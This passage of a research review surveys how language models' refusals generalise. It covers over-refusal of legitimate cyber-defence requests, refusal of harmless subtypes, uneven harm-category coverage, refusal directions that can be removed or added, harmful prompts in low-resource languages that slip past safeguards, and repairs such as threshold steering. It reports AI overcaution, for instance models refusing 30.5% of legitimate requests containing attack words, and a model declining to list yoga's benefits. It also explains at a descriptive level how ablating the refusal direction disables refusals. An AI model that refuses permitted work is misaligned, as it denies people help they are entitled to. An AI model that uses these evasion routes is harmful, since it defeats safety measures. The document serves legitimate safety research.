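### Alarming words in harmless requests

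If models rely on familiar wording to detect harm, they are likely to also refuse harmless requests that use it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B for this, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was an over-refusal.

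The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. But alarming words explain only a small part of the refusals, because few requests contained them. Together with the overall refusal rate of 12.2%, these figures imply that only about 120 requests did, and that they account for about 37 of the 291 refusals.

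Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of attack-related words or a claim of authorisation had an AUROC of 0.572, slightly better than chance. One that used an embedding of the whole request reached 0.827. Refused requests also tended to have other refused requests among their nearest neighbours in the embedding space. This suggests the models refuse requests based on their overall similarity to an attack rather than on a list of forbidden words.

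The study by Campbell and colleagues doesn't show that attack-related words themselves cause refusals. They describe the requests with and without those words as semantically equivalent, but students wrote them for different tasks. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and none about analysing logs, and students are more likely to write "payload" when they are working on malware. When the researchers rewrote some requests, they removed claims of authorisation, such as being on the defending team, but kept the attack-related words. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful intent from training examples and kept the other details, so their experiment is better evidence that harmless details can trigger refusals.

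The method for detecting refusals may have exaggerated the difference. Campbell and colleagues searched the answers for set phrases. In a sample of 200, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human annotators labelled 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain, so false positives may be most common for requests that mention attacks.

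This study suggests that a model can refuse a legitimate request that resembles an attack, while the rare-name experiment suggests that a model can accept a forbidden request that doesn't resemble its training examples. To detect both errors in the same model, a test needs harmful requests in unfamiliar words and harmless requests in alarming ones. Campbell and colleagues included no harmful requests, so their results don't show whether mild wording would have hidden a real attack.

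### From a topic to its subtypes

A model that must not discuss rivers should also decline to discuss the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT to test this. They took 394 harmless concepts from YAGO, a database that records which things are kinds or examples of others, and arranged them in a tree up to six levels deep. They made models refuse questions about one concept at a time, then asked about that concept, its subtypes, and its parents and siblings in the tree. Since the concepts are harmless, a model's earlier safety training should not affect the results much.

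The researchers compared five techniques. Only the last two in the table below involve training. The figures are averages over the four open models on which Vasisht and colleagues tried every technique, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters:

| Technique | Refused: target concept | Refused: subtypes | Answered: parents and siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 78% | 54% | 79% |
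| Instruction with examples and reasoning | 92% | 72% | 67% |
| Steering, when the topic is detected | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Supervised training | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Supervised training, then direct preference optimization | 63% | 46% | 85% |

Across all six models in the study, which also included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, refusal rates averaged 19 percentage points lower for subtypes than for the target concept. With supervised training the gap was only about 7 points, but this probably makes the method look better than it is. Besides 20 questions about the target, the training data included 20 about the subtypes that the model was supposed to generalize to. A developer who did not think to include subtypes in training could expect a larger gap.

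Adding preference training widened the gap to about 17 points and reduced refusals of the target concept itself. This goes against Lambert's view that preference training generalizes far better than supervised tuning. But Vasisht and colleagues used small models and only 960 comparisons per concept, and a company's preference training is very different in scale.

The models might have answered questions about the Nile because they hadn't learned that it is a river. To check, the researchers asked each model whether each subtype in the tree belonged to its parent concept. For most models and techniques, wrong answers could account for only about 35% of the failures. In the remaining cases, the model had apparently learned the relationship but didn't apply the rule, as the patchwork account predicts. However, the correct answer was always "True", so this check would overestimate the knowledge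 of a model that tends to agree with any statement.

Models refused the target about 7% more often for narrow concepts at the fifth level of the tree than for broad ones at the first, but they also refused more questions about the target's parents and siblings. One likely reason is that narrow concepts have closer neighbours. Two rivers have more in common than rivers and cities do, so it is harder for a model to learn to refuse questions about one river but not the other. A developer who adds safety examples about a narrow topic should also test the model on harmless questions about closely related topics.

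This spillover was worse for the 156 combinations of concepts in SELECT, such as dumping plastics in rivers. After supervised training on a combination, the four open models refused about 90% of questions about its subtypes but answered only 48% of questions about its parent and sibling concepts. Many real harms are combinations of harmless things. For example, a model that learns to refuse help with ruining a rival's sourdough starter before a baking contest should still explain how to feed a starter.

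SELECT is also one of the few sources of direct evidence about pretraining frequency. Vasisht and colleagues gave every concept the same number of examples, so coverage was roughly constant while frequency varied. They counted how often each concept and its subtypes appeared in Dolma, then correlated the counts with the results. The correlation was weak to moderate for most models and techniques, but high for Mistral 7B after preference training.

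This suggests that a concept's frequency in pretraining matters little once it has enough safety examples. The evidence is limited, because these models were not trained on Dolma, and a count of the word "Washington" mixes a person with several places. Also, few concepts that are well known enough to be in YAGO are very rare.

SELECT uses harmless concepts such as rivers, which a model has no inherent reason to avoid, so the model has to learn the boundaries of the rule from examples. With a real harm, the model may recognise the reason for refusing and apply it to subtypes that no example mentioned. SELECT may therefore underestimate how well refusals of poisoning or fraud generalize. It is a better guide to rules that depend on a developer's policy, such as not giving individual legal advice.

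### Uneven coverage of harm categories

Testers can miss a weakness because their test sets are uneven. In 2024, Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts from ten earlier safety test sets into 44 topics. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more prompts than most topics, and self-harm had about a third as many as those topics. Crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy were also underrepresented. Xie and colleagues wrote new prompts to fill the gaps, so their benchmark had ten for each topic.

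These were test sets, so the imbalance doesn't show what was in any company's training data. Refusal rates didn't simply follow the imbalance either. Across 56 models, compliance was lowest for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, at 9 to 11%, while most models readily gave legal advice. Some differences reflected policy. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics, which earlier versions had mostly refused, and OpenAI had published rules in May 2024 permitting such discussions.

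Some widely used tests still cover different types of harm unevenly. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyses the version of HarmBench included in HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. Of its roughly 400 harmful prompts, 100 are about copyright, 67 about cybercrime and 56 about chemical or biological harm, but only 25 are about harassment. If a model refused 50% of the harassment prompts and 95% of the prompts in every other category, its overall score would be about 92%, and the problem could easily go unnoticed. The same weakness in copyright would lower the score to about 84%. HarmBench does leave more room to tell models apart than the collection's other refusal tests, since its average pass rate is 67%, compared with 92 to 94% on the others.

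Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, give results by category for 16 models and settings, with 200 prompts in 14 categories. They counted an answer as a refusal if it didn't deliver what the user had asked for, even if it offered something safer. These are the refusal rates for four of the models in six of the categories:

| Harm category | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
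|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 100% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 100% | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Intellectual property | 100% | 100% | 70% | 56% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 89% | 50% | 86% | 75% |
| Defamation | 83% | 92% | 83% | 17% |
| Specialised advice | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Self-harm had relatively few prompts in the early test sets, but three of these four models refused at least 93% of requests about it. All four had their lowest or nearly lowest refusal rates for specialised advice, such as medical and legal questions. These subjects are very common on the web, so low pretraining frequency can't be the reason. Developers probably want their models to answer many such questions.

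The 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 on weapons may be misleading. Li and colleagues left out requests that a separate safety filter had blocked and a few answers that their automated judge couldn't classify. This removed six of Opus's 200 responses. The weapons category had only about ten prompts, so if all six were about weapons, the 50% would describe only about four answers. Counting blocked requests as refusals would better show what reaches the user.

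Models that reliably refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse others too, as the multilingual tests found, but this doesn't rule out large gaps between categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 92% of requests about violent crimes and 17% of those about defamation. A narrow subject can also have its own balance between harmful and harmless requests. *RefusalBench*, a 2026 test with biology prompts, measures this balance with Youden's *J*:

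*J* = harmful refusal rate − over-refusal rate

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones has a *J* of 0.10, while one that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a *J* of 0.55. *RefusalBench* (2026) finds that Grok 4.20 had a higher *J* than Claude Opus 4.7, although it refused about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its *J* was close to zero, so it barely distinguished requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

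A category on which a safety method performs poorly may still be common in pretraining data. In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict unsafe answers. The probes were least accurate for environmental crime, financial advice and the promotion of religion. The researchers suggest that these topics could be underrepresented in pretraining data, but they did not count how often the topics appear. The web contains a great deal of text about money and religion, so it seems more likely that few safety examples treat these topics as harmful.

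Training can make refusals more even. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for models that answer questions about images and locate objects in them. After safety training, the models refused at least about 86% of harmful requests in every category of one test, and more than 95% in most. In a test of social bias, refusal rates were mostly above 90%, and none of the nine categories was consistently lower than the others. The most room for improvement was in requests to harm robots or property, which are less common targets than people.

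Finding gaps in refusals takes more prompts than many tests have. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests on some topic, ten independent prompts will all be refused 35% of the time, and thirty about 4% of the time. Comparing a narrow topic with a broader one takes even more prompts. With 100 prompts on each and refusal rates of 90% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 10-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance.

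## How to tell failure to recognise harm from failure to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish these failures, but they need different repairs. If the model missed the harm, it has to learn what harmful requests look like in Amharic, which probably takes more Amharic text, more safety examples or both. If it detected the harm, a small adjustment may be enough to make it refuse. A developer who diagnoses the wrong failure could spend months collecting text the model didn't need, or could train the model to act on harm it barely detects.

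The model may also not have understood the request, as in the multilingual tests. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified what the user wanted in 99.2% of English requests, but in only 10.0 to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. When the models understood the request, they gave harmful answers about as often in those languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%).

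### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones. When they removed the resulting direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

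Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction works in other languages by translating the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages (the PolyRefuse dataset). The English direction controlled refusal in almost all of them, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. This suggests that the models use one refusal mechanism for many languages.

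Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues thought the models were worse at recognising harm in those languages. They used a silhouette score, on which 1 means perfect separation, to measure how cleanly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts fall into two clusters. English had the cleanest clusters, but the scores don't match the failures well. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German only 0.22, although Llama complied with just 3.5% of harmful prompts in German. The recognition explanation was therefore plausible in 2025, but the evidence for it was weak.

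### Harm scores that shift down

In June 2026, Aziz, Hanif and Koto argued the opposite in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each, and tested three open models. These are the average refusal rates by resource tier:

| Model | Harmful, high tier | Harmful, medium tier | Harmful, low tier | Harmless, low tier |
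|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

To find out whether the models detected the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a direction in the same way as Arditi and colleagues, from the activations *h* at the last token of each prompt:

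*v* = (average *h* for harmful prompts − average *h* for harmless prompts) / length of that difference

Dividing by the length gives *v* a length of 1. The harmfulness score of a prompt *x* is then its projection onto *v*, meaning how far its activations lie along that direction:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Arditi and colleagues call this kind of vector a refusal direction, while Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction. Models refuse nearly all harmful English prompts, so the difference between the two averages may reflect recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both, and the formula can't separate them.

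Aziz and colleagues extracted the direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other 13. It separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in the low-resource languages, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85, even where the models rarely refused. However, harmful prompts scored lower there than in the high-resource languages. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and the lower-resource tiers needed a larger amount.

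An example with invented numbers shows how a model can detect harm and still not refuse. Suppose it refuses any prompt that scores above 5:

| Language | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Swahili | 5.5, 4.5, 4, 3 | 2, 1.5, 1, 0 | 1 of 4 |

In both languages, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. The model refuses only one harmful prompt in Swahili because the other three fall below a threshold that works for English. If we lower the Swahili threshold to 2.5, the model refuses all four and still answers every harmless prompt.

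This only works if the harmless scores stay low. Suppose four other harmless Swahili prompts use alarming words and score 4.8, 4.2, 3.5 and 1. A harmful prompt now outscores a harmless one in 10 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625. The threshold of 2.5 still leads to refusal of every harmful prompt, but also of three of the four harmless ones. No other threshold does better when measured by the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. The later dispute is largely about whether harmless prompts actually score low, as in the first example, or often score as high as harmful ones, as in this one.

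### The threshold repair

The repair that Aziz and colleagues propose works while the model runs and leaves its weights alone:

1. A simple classifier reads the activations along ten dimensions, derived from the ten high-resource languages, and gives the prompt a score.
2. The researchers use 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to adjust the classifier and its threshold.
3. If a prompt scores above the threshold, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the activations. Otherwise it removes that direction.

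They measure success by selectivity, which is Youden's *J* (harmful refusal rate minus over-refusal rate) in percentage points. These are the averages over the six low-resource languages:

| Model | No repair | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |

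The overall average with the examples was 54.5, compared with 34.0 for the untouched models. Two rival steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. CAST therefore didn't help on average, and AdaSteer made the models worse, causing them to refuse more than half of the harmless prompts. The gain of about 20 points over the untouched models is a better measure of the method than its lead over these rivals.

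Llama got worse when the repair used no target-language examples. In Khmer, the share of harmful prompts it refused fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. The third step probably explains this, because when the classifier misses a harmful prompt, that step removes the direction that might have led the model to refuse it. Anyone who uses this method on a new language should therefore first compare the repaired model with the original.

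Even with the examples, the models refused only 67.2% of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages. In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures were prompts the classifier had missed. In Qwen, about two thirds were prompts the classifier had caught, but Qwen still didn't refuse after the method added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen didn't refuse most of them. Some of these answers may have been gibberish, since the automated judge had instructions to count garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals. That rule also affects the 43.9% refusal rate for the low tier, so the other 56.1% weren't all harmful answers.

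Restored refusals alone don't show that the models had recognised the harm, because adding this kind of direction can make a model refuse to discuss yoga. The repair's selectivity came from the classifier, which the researchers trained on labelled examples. This selectivity shows that the activations contain information that separates the two sets of prompts, but not that this information is about harm. The paper's title goes further than its conclusion, which is that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures.

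The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They differ from the harmful prompts in subject, vocabulary and tone as well as in harmfulness, so a classifier could separate the two sets fairly well by detecting talk of crime. *The Entanglement Wall* (July 2026) showed how large this problem can be even within one language. Its probes separated broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.996. On pairs of prompts about the same topic, the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and at their original thresholds the probes blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless prompts. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models where the study tried it. The information was therefore present in those models, but probes trained on the broad sets had not learned to use it.

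### Local wording in four African languages

In August, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote each one as people in their community would put it. The researchers computed a harmful-minus-harmless difference *r* in each language and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

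*retained* = 100 × (*r*_language · *r*_English) / (*r*_English · *r*_English)

At 100%, harmful prompts in the language stand out as far along the English direction as they do in English. At 0% they don't stand out along it at all, and a negative value means that they score lower than harmless prompts. These are the results for the literal translations:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
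|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Replacing literal wording with local wording made little difference. The Swahili figure for Llama went from 27.3% to 27.7%, and within each language the literal and local versions had nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Some rewrites were very small, such as a Swahili request for help with opening a fake bank account in which the local version replaces *bandia* with *feki*, another word for "fake". The weak connection to English is therefore mostly due to the language, and the study provides less evidence about harms that only local people would recognise.

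A model may still recognise harm when the retained percentage is low. Suppose the gap between the mean scores of harmful and harmless prompts is 10 units in English and 1 unit in Twi, so that Twi retains 10%. If each group's scores in Twi follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC is about 0.92. If the standard deviation is 2, it is about 0.64. The retained percentage doesn't measure this spread, so the small positive values are consistent with the finding that harm scores shift down but still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

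The negative values are harder to reconcile with the earlier results. In Llama, the average harmful Amharic prompt scored lower than the average harmless one, but Aziz and colleagues found that a similar direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well in the same model and language. The studies used different layers of Llama (16 and 10) and different prompts. Some of the "harmful" prompts in the African study are mild, such as a question about whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation.

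The harmless prompts are probably the bigger problem. Oppong and colleagues took them from a different source for almost every language. The English ones came from a collection of prompts for safety research, and the Twi ones came from a set of parallel English and Twi text. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi therefore also includes the difference between questions to a chatbot and ordinary translated sentences. That alone could make the Twi and English directions look unrelated.

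The study's evidence about behaviour is also mixed. The researchers estimate that the models would begin a standard refusal only about 1% of the time, but they give no English figure for comparison, and the estimate leaves out refusals in unusual wording or in the wrong language. They cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as proof that the model understood a harmful request and complied, but a native speaker commented on the same example that the model had only a limited understanding of the request. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

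### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The most direct challenge to Aziz and colleagues came in September from Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them to translations into nine languages. The easy test compared harmful requests with Alpaca instructions. The hard test used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B:

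| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The average drop from the easy test to the hard one was 0.003 in English, 0.017 in the high tier, 0.042 in the middle tier and 0.276 in the low tier. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave almost the same pattern, with a drop of 0.251 in the low tier. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages, and that this was not visible on the easy test.

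Balani and Panda take their hard prompts from XSTest but wrongly describe the 200 "harmful" ones as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, then made small edits to produce 200 that are unsafe. For example, they changed "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". If Balani and Panda used the 200 as their harmful class, their labels are right and only the description is wrong. The English AUROC of 0.997 suggests they did, since a probe would be unlikely to separate two sets of safe prompts that well.

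XSTest's dependence on English is a more serious difficulty. Some of its safe prompts use words with two meanings, such as "coke", and others use figures of speech, such as making someone "explode with laughter". A literal Amharic translation could turn the laughter question into one about explosives, and a high harm score would then be correct. French and Spanish share more of these expressions with English (both have a phrase for killing time), so their translations may keep more of the contrast.

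Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how many short runs of letters matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Generally poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain Telugu's larger drop. The check can't detect a lost idiom, though, because a word-for-word translation of "explode with laughter" would probably come back into English intact.

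The statistical evidence is also weaker than reported. After controlling for translation quality, the correlation between resource tier and the drop in Qwen was 0.695, with a reported *p*-value of 0.038. That value matches a calculation that ignores the control variable. Including it gives *p*-values of about 0.056 for Qwen and 0.049 for Aya, so both results are borderline significant.

The tier effect shrank to 0.28 once the researchers also controlled for how finely the tokenizer splits words. Qwen uses about one token for the Mandarin equivalent of an English word and about eight for the Telugu equivalent. With nine languages and two control variables, only a correlation above roughly 0.75 would be significant, so this result doesn't rule out a tier effect. Rarity may also cause some of its harm through splitting, since tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text and tend to split words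 more finely in languages that were rare in that text. But splitting can't fully explain the differences between languages, because Qwen splits Hindi as finely as Amharic, and Hindi lost only 0.069.

Several choices in the design make it hard to say what caused the drop:

- The hard test changed the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, so the two tests differ in more than how alike the two classes look.
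- The probes trained on the English versions of the very prompts they later scored in translation. They may have partly recognised individual prompts, which would help most in the languages that the model represents most like English.
- The easy test read Qwen's layer 13 and the hard test read layer 23, because those layers worked best in English. A low-resource language may carry the signal at another depth.

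The study didn't measure refusals, so although it can show that a probe fails on Amharic, it can't show that the same weakness causes the model to answer harmful Amharic requests.

### Evidence from other models

In another August study, *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) avoided some of these problems. They tested Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages, on harmful prompts that were each matched with a harmless version. They measured the harm direction at the prompt, as the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and separately measured the refusal direction at the point where the model gives its verdict, as the difference between refused and answered requests.

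The harm direction was nearly the same in all six languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the five Indian languages. However, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was at least a third smaller outside English. The refusal direction was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. In this model, detecting harm and producing a refusal are therefore different processes.

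Kompella and Mahajan also added the same amount of the harm direction to harmful and harmless requests that the model had answered in the Indian languages. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests and only 4% of the harmless ones. No outside classifier chose which requests to alter, so the difference must come from something the model had already computed about them. This makes the result better evidence of a failure to refuse than the threshold repair.

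They also suggest that the signal gets lost in the later steps that turn detection into refusal, which seem to differ more between languages. Sarvam sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised parts, called experts. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but in the last layer at most two were.

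But these languages aren't rare for Sarvam, because its developer built it for them. Sarvam also reasons mostly in English before answering, which may help it detect harm. The test used few prompts, so the true rate behind the 65% could plausibly be from 50% to 78%.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 14B in English and rarer languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, harmful and harmless prompts were also poorly separated at the layer that worked best for English. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction at earlier layers, so a probe fixed at the English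 layer would underestimate what the model detects. Ivanova didn't report how often the model refused harmless prompts with this direction added, and used machine translations that no native speaker had checked.

Both failures probably occur. Aziz and colleagues have shown that models often have some usable information about harm in languages where they rarely refuse, and that a small amount of data can get them to use it. But Balani and Panda have shown that a good score on easy prompts doesn't establish that this information is about harm. Neither group has shown what causes most failures in the rarest languages. The work on Sarvam makes failure to refuse the more likely explanation where the model knows the language well. In the rarest languages, models may fail to recognise harm, since Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Minionese* that harm probes worked well in most of 18 languages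 but fell to near chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

All this evidence comes from open models with at most 30 billion parameters. The balance between failing to recognise harm and failing to refuse may differ in larger commercial models, some of which are least safe in English.

### An experiment that would decide between them

A decisive experiment would measure recognition and refusal on the same prompts in the same model. Native speakers would write the prompts in pairs, so that the contrast doesn't depend on English idioms. One prompt might ask how to secretly ruin a neighbour's yoghurt culture, and the other how to tell whether your own has gone bad. The researchers would first ask the model, in a separate conversation, to explain in English what each prompt is asking for, and keep only the pairs it explained correctly.

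They would then train one probe on English pairs and another on pairs in the target language, neither of which had appeared in the test. A separate set of prompts would decide which layer to read in each language. Finally, they would add the same amount of the harm direction to both prompts in each pair, and repeat this with a random direction as a control. The important cases are the harmful prompts that the model answered:

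| Measurement | If the model missed the harm | If it detected the harm but didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the English probe | Near 0.5 | High |
| AUROC of the target-language probe | Near 0.5 | High |
| Effect of adding the harm direction | The model refuses both twins about equally often | The model refuses mainly the harmful twin |

A third possible result is that the English probe fails and the target-language probe succeeds. That would mean the model represents harm differently in this language than in English. A threshold borrowed from English would then be useless, but a modest number of examples in the target language might be enough.

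With about 200 answered harmful prompts and their twins per language, an AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.02. The number of languages matters more, because separating rarity from word splitting requires languages that are equally rare but whose words are split very differently, and nine are too few for that.

Running the full experiment requires access to the model's activations, which for most commercial models only the developer has. An outside tester can instead send the model a request, then ask it in a fresh conversation whether that request is harmful. If the model complied with the request but classifies it as harmful, it more likely failed to refuse than failed to recognise the harm. This test gives weaker evidence than a probe because the question may prompt the model to look for harm it would otherwise have missed.

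## How to extend safe behaviour to rare inputs

Threshold correction, the repair tested in the last section, only helps a model act on harm it already detects. To go further, developers can add training examples in rare languages and on rare topics, change what the examples teach, include safety material in pretraining, or try to remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on well-known harms, which makes much of the evidence about rare inputs indirect.

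### How far English-only training carries

The option that takes the least work is to train in English and rely on the model to generalize to other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found early evidence that this can work. They trained several multilingual models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English continuations. They then gave each model prompts in 17 languages that tend to elicit toxic text, and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations per prompt was toxic. The rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. They adjusted under 2% of the larger models' parameters, which probably explains the smaller effect.

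Earlier studies found that training a model in English to refuse harmful requests carried over poorly to other languages. Reducing toxic language may be easier. Li, Yong and Bach found that the same neurons in mGPT responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and that training on English examples suppressed them. By contrast, a polite request for help with fraud contains no toxic words, so the model has to understand what the user wants. Even the reduction in toxicity was uneven, with mGPT improving least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The training carried over better to languages in which a model could match sentences with their English translations, so developers can use that matching test to predict where English examples will be enough.

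Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusal itself. They started with two Llama 3.1 models that no longer had a working refusal direction and trained them with direct preference optimization on up to 12 European languages. These are the shares of unsafe answers in the six languages they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian):

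| Training data | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the unsafe answers in both models. But after English-only training, the larger model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of Slovenian prompts, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. For the smaller 8B model, the paper's results show that the 12-language version was the least safe of the four versions, although its text describes 12-language training as the safest for both models.

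The smaller model's success with English examples may come partly from switching languages. After English-only training, it answered in the user's language nearly 40% less often in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe but serves a Slovak user poorly. The 70B model nearly always answered in the user's language.

The 12-language set in the table is also 12 times as large as the English one, so the effect of adding languages is mixed with the effect of adding examples. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, which avoids this problem. On average over the other 11 languages, the English-trained model gave unsafe answers 2.7% of the time and the Latvian-trained model 22.0%. Even in Latvian, the English-trained model gave unsafe answers slightly less often than the Latvian-trained one (6.2% against 8.1%). This fits Shen and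 colleagues' finding that a model can't make good use of examples in a language it knows poorly.

These results probably overstate how far English-only training carries to rare inputs. Polish would count as high-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds, and none of the languages is as scarce as Twi or Yoruba. The harm categories were also the same in training and testing. Both models had been through Meta's safety training before they lost the refusal direction, so the new examples may have only restored behaviour the models had already learned.

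### What more languages and local topics add

A developer who wants examples in dozens of languages can't easily hire native speakers to write them all. *How I Aligned Your Model* generates them from templates instead. For example, a request to ruin a rival's sourdough starter would become a request to ruin "[someone's food]" before "[an event]". A model translates the template, then fills the slots with harmful details, harmless details, or things specific to the local culture. This turned 2,500 English requests into a validated set of 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The paper reserves the prompts derived from 500 of those requests for testing.

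They trained four small models on refusals and harmless answers, followed by direct preference optimization on the models' own outputs. The table compares each model before and after both stages. The unsafe answers and refusals come from a separate test set in up to 60 languages, and the last column is a test of school mathematics:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics |
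|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
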